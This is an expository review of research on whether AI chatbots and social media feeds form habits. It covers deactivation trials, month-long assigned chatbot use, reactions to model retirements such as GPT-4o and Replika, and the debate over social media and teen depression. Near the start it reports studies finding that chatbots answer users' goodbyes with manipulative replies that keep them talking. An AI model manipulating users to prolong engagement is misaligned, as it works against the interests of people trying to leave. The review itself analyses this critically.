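| Hint at something left to say (De Freitas and colleagues) | 82 seconds longer | No clear change in intention to quit |

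A rough calculation suggests that chatbots' manipulative replies to goodbyes add little to total use. De Freitas and colleagues found that people said goodbye in about 12% of conversations in two datasets from modern chatbots. If 37% of those goodbyes received a manipulative reply, about 4% of conversations would be affected. Even if each such reply added 82 seconds, the average conversation would be less than four seconds longer. The increase would be larger for heavy users, because people said goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations. It could also be larger if manipulative replies sometimes led people to continue for another hour, which the ten-minute limit made impossible.

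A company could therefore remove these hooks, as Flourish shows, and people would probably use the app almost as much. That would be worth doing for people who are trying to leave, but it wouldn't make a companion app much less habit-forming. Memory seems removable too, since it had no effect on most outcomes in the British trial. Better replies brought people back to Chai, and a company can't remove those without making the product worse.

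Developers can make a model less warm and still have it answer questions, and in the British trial this reduced people's interest in AI companionship. The change would hardly affect people who use an assistant to write code, but warmth is much of what people seeking company want.

Feeds have more features than chatbots that a company could change without changing the content itself. Autoplay is the clearest example, and a platform where people follow friends can even remove its ranking. But people still spent about four-fifths as much time on Facebook without ranking, and TikTok depends on it so heavily that removing it would leave little of the product. So in both feeds and chatbots, the features that are easiest to remove mostly affect how long people stay, while what people find there seems to do more to bring them back.

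## Experiments and events that take the product away

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay people to give up an app for several weeks. How much people use the app afterwards helps to show why they used it before. Suppose, for example, that the café on a man's way home closed for a month. If he had gone there because he needed company, he would probably go back as often as before once it reopened. If he had gone mostly out of habit, he might walk past, because a month of going straight home had weakened the link between the walk and the café. Researchers choose at random who gives up the app, so they can separate habit from lasting need better than usage records can.

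The test's results can be ambiguous. The man who walks past may have found a better café, and the man who goes straight back may have a lasting need or an addiction, in which relapse is common. Lower use after a break is still reasonable evidence that past use had been sustaining itself, but a full return is harder to interpret. Knowing how people felt during the break helps, because someone in withdrawal should feel worse.

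### Breaks from Facebook and Instagram

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These people spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. Their well-being improved. Afterwards, they used Facebook much less than the comparison group and put a lower monetary value on it. The habit explanation predicts this, though some of them may have discovered that they didn't miss Facebook much.

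*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger trial, run before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of these users $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Researchers at Meta worked on the trial with unpaid academics, who had the final say over the analysis.

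Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. The Instagram gain was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111.

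The people who took only one week off provide an unplanned test of habit. About 90% of them used their platform on any given day before the trial, and about 90% did afterwards. A week away apparently made no difference to whether people opened the app each day, although they may have spent less time on it. In the earlier trial, four weeks away from Facebook did reduce later use, so this kind of habit may take more than a week to weaken.

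Tracking software on some participants' phones also showed that deactivating Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day, but total time on phone apps by only 9 minutes. People who gave up Instagram moved all of that time to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. Someone whose real habit was picking up the phone whenever they were bored could therefore have kept doing so throughout the six weeks.

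The trial also left out the people who would have found deactivating hardest. Everyone in it had agreed to deactivate for $25 a week, and fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the trial. Someone who couldn't imagine a week without Instagram would presumably have asked for more money or ignored the invitation.

### How much social media use comes from poor self-control

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid people to cut down rather than stop. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed software that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps.

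While the payments lasted, this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a fall of 39%. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. If people had been responding only to their needs of the moment, their use should have returned to normal as soon as the money stopped.

People had predicted this quite accurately but did little about it. They knew about the payments three weeks in advance, so anyone planning ahead would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. They cut down early only about 12% as much as the researchers' model predicted for people who took full account of their habits.

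A second randomly chosen group could set daily time limits on their own phones. The software closed an app when its limit was reached, and in most cases the person couldn't override this immediately. Although nobody was paid to use the limits, 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. People also gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which makes sense only if they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

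From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because each lapse also leads to more use later through habit. If every extra minute led to another 0.54 minutes later, an initial 22 minutes would add about 12 more, those 12 would add between 6 and 7, and so on, for a total of 22 ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 48. The actual model is more elaborate and depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade.

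The 31% measures use that people would have chosen to avoid, so it isn't the share that is habitual. Someone who happily reads the news on a phone at breakfast every morning has a habit without a self-control problem. The 31% is also an average, and the effect varies widely between people. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the effect below 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and above 100 minutes for 13%.

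The brief also reports that paying people to cut down improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, the same as four weeks without Facebook had in 2018. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction, with no significant change in happiness, depression or anxiety. The experiment took place in 2020, before short videos had spread across most platforms, and its six apps did not include TikTok. It also counted time in web browsers, so some of the "social media" use in the estimate was ordinary web browsing.

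### Two weeks without AI assistants

The closest equivalent for chatbots is a trial that ran from May to July 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days, for an $80 bonus, and 319 to give them up for one day, for $5.71. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants. It also checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations to detect messages sent from a phone.

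Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the long-break group than in the one-day group, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The long-break group also saw more people in person and felt they had more social support. The difference in time spent socialising grew as the days passed, but averaged over the whole period it was not statistically significant. Mood, general well-being and time spent working didn't change.

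When asked how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the long-break group described an improvement and another 42% noticed little or no change. Some had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. But only 8% mentioned turning to people in this way, so it may explain only part of the effect.

Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while how much time they usually spent on it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. That would fit a habit built by repetition, but people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

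Two weeks after the break ended, the long-break group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also reported spending less time with AI than the one-day group did, by 0.43 standard deviations, but the usage records don't clearly support this. Long-break participants who shared their records had spent about 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT over the two weeks than before the trial, or roughly five minutes a day, but this change did not differ significantly from the one-day group's.

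People who have just earned $80 for avoiding AI may believe they use it less than they do. The trial of phone notifications found a similar mismatch between what people believed and what their phones recorded. But the AI trial's usage records covered only ChatGPT, and people may have cut down on other assistants. Only 326 people shared their records, too few to detect a small effect. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether two weeks away from AI weakens the habit of using ChatGPT.

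Among participants who completed the survey at the end of the break, 81% of the long-break group and 92% of the one-day group had followed the rules throughout. If everyone who dropped out is counted as breaking the rules, the long-break figure falls to 70%. The extension couldn't detect the use of another company's assistant on a phone, and participants who admitted to it could lose their bonus.

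More people dropped out of the one-day group, with 74% completing that survey compared with 86% of the long-break group. This could distort the results if, for example, the less lonely members of the one-day group were more likely to leave. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for who had dropped out, which is reassuring to the extent that the adjustment worked. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis.

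The trial provides very little evidence about companion apps. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Relationships and personal reflection made up about 3% of the topics in their conversations. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write reports has the same reason to open it after the break as before it, so even a full return to earlier levels of use wouldn't show much about habit.

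### Feeds and assistants after a break

| Product | Reduction in use | Change in mood or well-being | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Four weeks off | 0.09 better | Much lower |
| Facebook, 2020 | Six weeks off, compared with one | 0.06 better | Daily use back to about 90% after one week off |
| Instagram, 2020 | Six weeks off, compared with one | 0.04 better | Daily use back to about 90% after one week off |
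| Six phone apps, 2020 | 39% less for three weeks | 0.09 better | 19 minutes a day lower, then 12 |
| AI assistants, 2026 | 14 days off, compared with one | No clear change | Lower by people's own account, unclear in ChatGPT's records |

The evidence of habit is firmer for feeds, mainly because software recorded the lasting fall in phone use and the Facebook trial was three times the size of Zhao and colleagues'. This doesn't show that feeds form stronger habits than assistants. A two-week break from Facebook might have had equally unclear effects on later use, and a longer break from ChatGPT might have clearly reduced later use.

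None of these breaks made the average person feel worse, which is evidence against severe withdrawal from either product. But the 2020 Facebook and Instagram survey came at the end of a six-week break and asked about the previous four weeks, so a few bad days at the start would hardly have affected the answers. A small group could also have suffered without changing the average much.

### When a company changes or closes a chatbot

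No comparable trial has paid devoted companion users to stop, but companies have often cut them off without their consent. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. It compares Reddit posts from before and after each event, allowing for trends in other forums. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after the events. Several of these increases were larger when the company had removed or restricted features the relationship depended on.

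The size of these reactions doesn't show how strongly users react to most changes. Do and colleagues included an event only if users had visibly objected to it, except when a service had closed or users had lost their companion completely. Upset users are also more likely to post, so distress in forum posts can rise more than distress among users as a whole.

Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 is one of the best-documented events. Users could still talk to their companions, but many felt the character they knew was gone, and some compared the change to a death. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research that compared Replika users' Reddit posts with reactions to OpenAI's switch to GPT-5. Both changes were unpopular, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often described their companion's personality as completely lost.

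In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for over a year, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how many of ChatGPT's users felt this way.

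OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had previously brought the model back because some subscribers preferred its conversational style and needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag up to the end of March. Some users objected more to how the company had made and handled the decision than to losing a companion.

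The change resembled the test of attachment suggested earlier, in which users get a replacement with equal abilities but a different personality. Many protesters thought the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this by scoring 2,100 replies to emotionally difficult messages from GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models, and found no detectable difference in empathy. If the replacement was equally empathetic, the protesters were probably attached to something more specific than empathy. But the newest model tested was GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. An empathy score may also miss the humour or phrasing that made GPT-4o feel familiar.

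In late November 2025, Character.AI barred people under 18 from open-ended chats, under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes a teenager who had used the app to manage their mental health and no longer could. Others accepted limits on sexual content but objected to also losing the app's support and creative uses.

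Knowing how many of these teenagers got back onto the app would help research on habit. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that people can easily sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. Returning this way would show that they wanted the app a good deal, but not whether habit, attachment or an unfinished story brought them back.

### Is it grief or withdrawal?

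In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu compares the anger, distress and grief of Replika users to withdrawal, but these feelings could equally be signs of bereavement. One way to tell the two apart is to see whether a substitute helps. Almost any brand of cigarette will relieve a smoker who has run out, but another dog won't console someone whose dog has died.

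By this standard, much of what users describe looks more like grief. Do and colleagues recount that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, a researcher collected accounts from 58 of its users. Most experienced the loss as a complex emotional event, often describing it as a death, and many tried to recreate the same companion on another platform rather than start with a new character. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they had warning before an AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. A warning gives people time to say goodbye, which should ease grief more than it eases a craving.

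In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Replika users expected to mourn losing their AI companion more than losing a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than losing a pet. They didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion, so they seem to have meant something other than ordinary annoyance. These are predictions by people who had chosen to have an AI companion, and they may misjudge how long the feeling would last.

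The Replika case remains ambiguous because the company removed a rewarding activity and, in users' eyes, changed the character at the same time. Users who switched to another erotic chatbot and soon felt better would mainly have missed the activity, while those who still longed for the old Replika would have missed the character. The same person could also have missed both.

Grief can affect use much as habit does, though it isn't evidence of habit. Someone who mourns a particular companion has a strong reason to go back as soon as it returns, even if a long break has weakened the old routine. A deactivation experiment might show that such users fully resume their earlier use without showing why.

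Feeds have provoked protests too. Lai mentions campaigns such as #RIPTwitter and #SaveTikTok, in which users objected to changes or threats to a platform. They may well have mourned the communities they found there, but the trials showed little sign of grief for a feed itself. People who gave up Instagram for six weeks spent the time on other apps and felt, if anything, slightly better. Switching apps doesn't mean their habit was weak, and none of these trials took every feed away at once.

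## Trials that assign people to talk to a chatbot every day

Several research teams have asked people to talk to a chatbot every day for one to four weeks, the opposite of a deactivation experiment. Unlike studies of Replika fans or Reddit posters, these trials include people who would never have sought out a chatbot for company.

Daily use in these trials isn't evidence of habit, because participants are told to use the chatbot every day and may be paid to do so. It would be better evidence if they used it for longer than required or kept using it after the trial ended. A month of assigned use might also affect participants in other ways, such as how often they eat with their families.

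### A month with ChatGPT

In one of the best-known of these trials, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, to talk with a neutral voice or to talk with a more expressive one. They also assigned some people a personal prompt each day and others an impersonal one, and let the rest talk about anything. Participants received $100 for finishing, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a related paper from OpenAI.

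Most participants probably did little more than they had to. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or roughly 11 per person per day, and the researchers had excluded people with fewer than ten messages a session. A few people may have talked for much longer than the average. The last survey came on day 28, so the trial can't show who carried on without being paid.

The 981 participants were also the most persistent of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers removed 644 people for missing too many daily tasks and another 101 for using the chatbot too little. Some of them may have been tired of the surveys, but others may have found ChatGPT dull, and a study of habit would need to count people who lost interest in the chatbot.

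### How the published results changed

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people who talked to the chatbot by voice seemed less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, although this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also less dependent. In the revised version, from October 2025, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of either the mode (voice or text) or the kind of conversation on any of the four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

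The earlier differences may have been due to chance. Two modes and two kinds of conversation were each compared with a reference group on four outcomes, which makes 16 comparisons. If nothing had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 56% chance (1 − 0.95^16) that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

The revised result doesn't mean that ChatGPT had no effect, since everyone in the trial used it. Guingrich and Graziano write in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. Because no group went without a chatbot, either change could have had another cause, such as the time of year.

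Both versions found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier, were more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. The links were small, and they aren't evidence that heavier use caused these problems, because the researchers didn't assign people to use it more. If someone's partner moved out in the second week, she might have talked to ChatGPT for longer and also become lonelier. Adjusting for how lonely she was on the first day wouldn't account for that later change.

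Loneliness may also have led people to use ChatGPT more, as Folk and Dunn's surveys suggest. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang cautions against concluding that more use necessarily harms people.

### Whom people would rather talk to

In an August 2026 paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues report that a month of using ChatGPT shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans. This is a stronger claim than the earlier paper's, but it comes from a further analysis of the same 981 people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

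At the start and end of the trial, participants chose whom they would like to talk to about personal issues. They could choose more than one option, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, then 43.2% | 82.6%, then 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9%, then 34.4% | 80.5%, then 75.1% |
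| Impersonal | 20.2%, then 19.0% | 83.1%, then 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4%, then 31.9% | 82.1%, then 76.5% |

The people given impersonal prompts also talked to ChatGPT nearly every day, but their preferences hardly changed, so frequent use alone doesn't explain the shift. People seem to have become more willing to confide in ChatGPT because they had tried doing so and liked it.

The groups were surprisingly different before they started, at 31.6% and 20.2%. With about 327 people in each, random assignment would rarely produce a gap that wide. One possible explanation is that people who disliked the idea of confiding in AI were more likely to drop out if their prompts were personal. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but those who stayed may also have been easier to win over.

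The shift was also measured by what people said they would do. It is consistent with the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, in which using a warm one for a month increased interest in AI companionship, but neither trial recorded whom people turned to afterwards. A large majority still wanted to talk to a human as well.

### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of that choice. After five minutes of texting, 70.1% of those who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

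Most of this difference arose because talking to a stranger made people more willing to do it again, rather than because a short chat with AI made people want more. About 68% of the people assigned to a chatbot had chosen AI beforehand, and their preference barely changed. Among the people assigned to a stranger, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. They had found strangers much less judgmental than they expected.

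Only people who had asked for a chatbot rated it above a human stranger on every measure of quality. An AI model rated the chatbot's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted a chatbot. Trials that assign chatbots at random may therefore underestimate chatbots' appeal to people who seek them out.

### A daily personal conversation in France

The largest trial included people who carried on as usual. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The trial had 12,365 participants, half of whom got this instruction, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

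Instructing people to talk to a chatbot every day substantially increased how much they used AI for emotional and social purposes. After a month, they had become lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the comparison group, and they ate dinner alone more often. Yet they rated their conversations with AI as more pleasant than the comparison group did.

These effects could be quite small. According to the researchers' plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), 8,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, about the size of the gain from six weeks without Facebook. With 12,000 people, an even smaller difference would be statistically significant.

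The main analysis compares everyone who got the instruction, including people who ignored it, with everyone who didn't, so the effect on people who held the conversations might be larger. If the instruction raised average loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations but only half of the people given it followed it, the rise among those who did would be about 0.10, assuming it had no effect on the others. The researchers never saw the conversations. Participants kept a private record of the days they talked to AI and reported the total at the end, so this measure of compliance depends on their honesty and memory.

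Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone who has heard that chatbots make people lonely may look harder for signs of loneliness after a month of talking to one. This is less likely to affect an answer about how many dinners someone ate alone in the past week than an answer about feelings, so the dinner result is one of the more persuasive ones, although participants also answered that question from memory.

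The comparison group also didn't spend time every day on their feelings, goals and worries. Doing so might lower someone's mood even without a chatbot. The researchers had foreseen that the conversations might encourage people to dwell on problems instead of resolving them, and Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that this could leave someone "slightly less inclined to go out". The British trial found a similar small difference between emotional and political conversations. A group that kept a diary about personal matters for the same length of time would have helped separate the effect of the topic from the effect of AI.

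The French trial provides little evidence about habit because its second and last survey came at the end of the 28 days. The plan did include asking people how many euros they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a week. The researchers thought this sum might rise even if people's well-being didn't, which would resemble wanting something without benefiting from it.

### Who carried on afterwards

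Two smaller trials tested whether people continued once they no longer had to. In one, 296 first-semester university students did a daily task for two weeks on Discord, a messaging app. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with a bot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal friend who listened, sympathised and checked in.

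After the trial, the students who had texted a stranger were the most likely to continue, followed by those who had texted Sam, the chatbot designed to please. Those who had written in a journal, a solitary task that most people would find dull, were the least likely to continue.

The stranger may have had an advantage partly because either student could restart the conversation. If each had a 20% chance of writing first on a given day, there would be a 36% chance that at least one of them would. Ignoring a fellow student's message is also ruder than ignoring a bot's. Some students may have kept texting because they were becoming friends rather than out of habit.

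The other trial, by Guingrich and Graziano, compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games from the *New York Times* (Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword). The 183 participants had to spend at least ten minutes a day on their assigned task and send screenshots to prove it. They earned $110 for completing the study, plus up to $10 for each week in which they did the task on at least five days. Both groups did it on an average of 6.6 days a week.

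Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. The table includes all of them, while the 65% and 43% given earlier are based only on people who had continued at all.

| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Continued at all after the trial | 14 of 65 (22%) | 40 of 65 (62%) |
| Still continuing four weeks later | 6 of 65 (9%) | 26 of 65 (40%) |

Both groups did their task about equally often and for the same pay, so neither frequency nor pay can explain the difference. After three weeks of near-daily conversation, fewer than one in ten people in the Replika group had formed a lasting habit of using it. This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that companion chatbots quickly become a habit for anyone who tries them.

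The comparison may be a little unfair to Replika. The researchers asked its users not to share sensitive or identifying information, which rules out much of what people tell a close friend. The word games are also exceptionally popular, and some participants may have known them already. Six people out of 65 is still a reason for caution, since a product that keeps one new user in ten could have many regular users.

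People were much more likely to go back to Wordle than to Replika, even though Wordle ends after one puzzle a day and chatbots and feeds have no clear end. An endless supply of content may prolong a session, but people will evidently return to a product every day without it.

None of these trials compared a chatbot with a feed. The closest was the earlier 15-minute experiment that included videos, but it measured loneliness, not whether people returned. The word game results show that at least one ordinary pastime can be more habit-forming than a companion chatbot for people who have chosen neither. TikTok might be more or less habit-forming than the games in the same test. It would also be harder to test this way, because few adults who might enjoy it have never tried it.

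### Relief after a chat and loneliness after a month

Students who chatted with the chatbot, Sam, felt less negative afterwards, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But after two weeks, only the students who had texted a person were less lonely than before. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that the chatbot users were just as lonely as the students who had written a sentence a day.

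The study's lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. Students were more likely to respond in kind when a person showed them empathy than when Sam did. This fits the observation that a chatbot has no tangible needs for its user to meet. Li's suggestion is only a possible explanation, because the researchers didn't assign any students to a chatbot that needed their help.

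De Freitas and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), finding that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. They also measured people's loneliness before and after daily chats for a week. De Freitas wrote in the Greek newspaper To Vima that about 1,100 people took part. Loneliness fell after the chats, but it also gradually declined over the week in the comparison group, so a drop from the first day to the last would have been weak evidence that the chatbot had helped.

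These findings can all be true if the relief wears off. Suppose someone's loneliness is 40 on a 100-point scale each evening, falls to 33 after a chat and returns to 40 by the next evening. A researcher who measures it before and after each chat will find relief every time, while one who measures it only before the first and last chats will find no change. If the chats also replace an occasional dinner with friends, the score before each chat might rise to 41 over the month, even though each chat still helps.

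The size of the trials explains some of the remaining disagreement. The table below estimates the smallest effect, in standard deviations, that each trial had an 80% chance of detecting. It uses the same standard formula as the French plan.

| Trial | Chatbot compared with | Effect on loneliness | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | Life as usual | Higher | About 0.05 |
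| Fang and colleagues | Other kinds of chatbot conversation | No clear difference | About 0.2 |
| UBC Psychology | One sentence in a journal | No clear difference | About 0.4 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | No clear difference | About 0.45 |

The French trial could detect an increase in loneliness of 0.05 or 0.1 standard deviations, but the other three probably could not. Their null results are therefore evidence against a large effect in either direction, but not against a small harmful one. In the trial where people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which is consistent with the French result.

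Participants' other options for company also matter. First-year students have hundreds of potential friends nearby, so an hour with a chatbot could easily replace an hour with one of them. The study's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, thinks AI companions might be more useful to isolated people, such as some older adults. A widower who rarely leaves his flat, for example, might give up only time watching television to talk to a chatbot.

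Talking to a chatbot every day may even make some people want human company more. Guingrich and Graziano found that after one and two weeks, Replika users had a stronger desire for someone to talk to, for support and for company than the word-game players (about 1.9 compared with 1.5 on a five-point scale). The difference was gone by day 21. Because the questions referred only to "someone", we can't tell whether people wanted a friend or another conversation with Replika.

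Dunn and Folk's year-long surveys raised the possibility of a cycle in which loneliness leads people to chatbots, which then make them slightly lonelier. The French trial supports the idea that chatbots make people lonelier, and the pleasantness of the conversations would give people a reason to keep coming back. But most of the Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's trial stopped as soon as they could. If the cycle exists, it probably only affects people who were looking for company before they opened the app.

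## Which findings about harm from social media apply to chatbots

Psychologists have studied the harms of social media for much longer than those of chatbots, so people who worry about chatbots often draw on that research. How much of it applies depends on what causes the harm. If feeds make teenagers unhappy by keeping them up at night, chatbots could do the same. If the cause is seeing photographs of a party they weren't invited to, a private conversation with a chatbot is unlikely to have that effect.

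### How strong the association is

Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, combined 153 studies that followed children and teenagers over time, 69 of them on social media. The table gives some of the correlations they found with social media use.

| Outcome | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Problematic internet use | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) |
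| Substance use | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.19) |
| Behavioural problems | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) |
| Depression | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.12) |
| Academic achievement | −0.07 (−0.11 to −0.02) |

A correlation of 0.09 means that differences in social media use account for less than 1% of the variation in depression (0.09² = 0.0081), but heavy users can still have a much higher risk of depression than light users. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour.

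Both figures can be right. If 20 of 100 heavy users and 90 of 900 other teenagers are depressed, heavy users have double the risk (20% against 10%), but the correlation is only about 0.10. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would have caused 10 of the 110 cases. A health official might well want to prevent those 10, even though heavy use would explain very little about why some teenagers are depressed and others aren't.

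Showing that heavy use causes any of the difference is much harder. Only about a fifth of the effects that Teague and colleagues collected were adjusted for how the young people were doing at the start. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*, the Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben warns that children who are already struggling may spend more time on social media. She still thinks the review strengthens the claim that social media might do harm. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, thinks effects this small could come from flaws in the studies. The association with depression remained when Teague and colleagues kept only the studies they rated as good, which counts somewhat against Ferguson's view. But even a study rated as good may not have ruled out Orben's explanation.

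### The dispute over cause

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, is the best-known advocate of the view that social media is a major cause of young people's distress. He and Rausch argue that social media is not safe for teenagers now, and that its spread in the early 2010s caused much of the later rise in depression and anxiety. They treat these as separate questions and accept that the second is harder to settle.

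Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* describes Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, as one of Haidt's more thoughtful critics. She argues that when studies do find a link over time between social media use and poor mental health, it is because young people with existing mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't support this, and that most good recent studies find that heavier use predicts later depression.

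Two newer studies each lend some support to Haidt or his critics. Pedro (2026), in *Social media and young people's mental health*, describes a Swedish study that followed more than 3,000 young people for five years. Time on social media didn't predict their later mental health once the researchers accounted for differences at the start, so Haidt's critics may be right that hours of use are a poor guide to harm. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes an American study of compulsive use that followed more than 11,000 adolescents, also for five years. Compulsive use and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, though the study found no such cycle with anxiety. Haidt may therefore be right about teenagers who have lost control of their use.

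Experiments haven't settled the dispute either. Haidt and Rausch cite an analysis of 32 trials in which cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. Ferguson combined 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088, which was not statistically significant. Other researchers then divided his studies by length. Breaks of less than a week made people feel worse by 0.175, and longer ones made them feel better by 0.156. People may go through a few days of withdrawal before they benefit, but dividing up studies after seeing their results makes it easier to mistake chance for a pattern.

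Four more experiments, with over 870 young adults, found no benefit from an instruction to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. But *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most of the people told to cut back went over their limits. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether giving this advice helps than about whether following it does.

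Official bodies have also disagreed. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three American reports from 2023 and 2024. The Surgeon General's office wanted to limit children's access to social media. The National Academies found that published research didn't support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health across the population. The American Psychological Association considered social media neither inherently harmful nor beneficial. The three reports cited similar kinds of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

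Recent reviews mostly reach moderate conclusions about how much social media harms young people. *Connected but at Risk* (Marano, Lisci and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the effects depend on who uses social media, how and why. It cites an analysis in which digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health* reviews five years of studies and lists many online risks to young people, but finds that weak methods still limit claims about cause. In *Debate*, Welsey‐Smith and Fleming (2025) think the harms are small but fairly consistent, and that because so many young people are exposed, governments should act without waiting for certainty.

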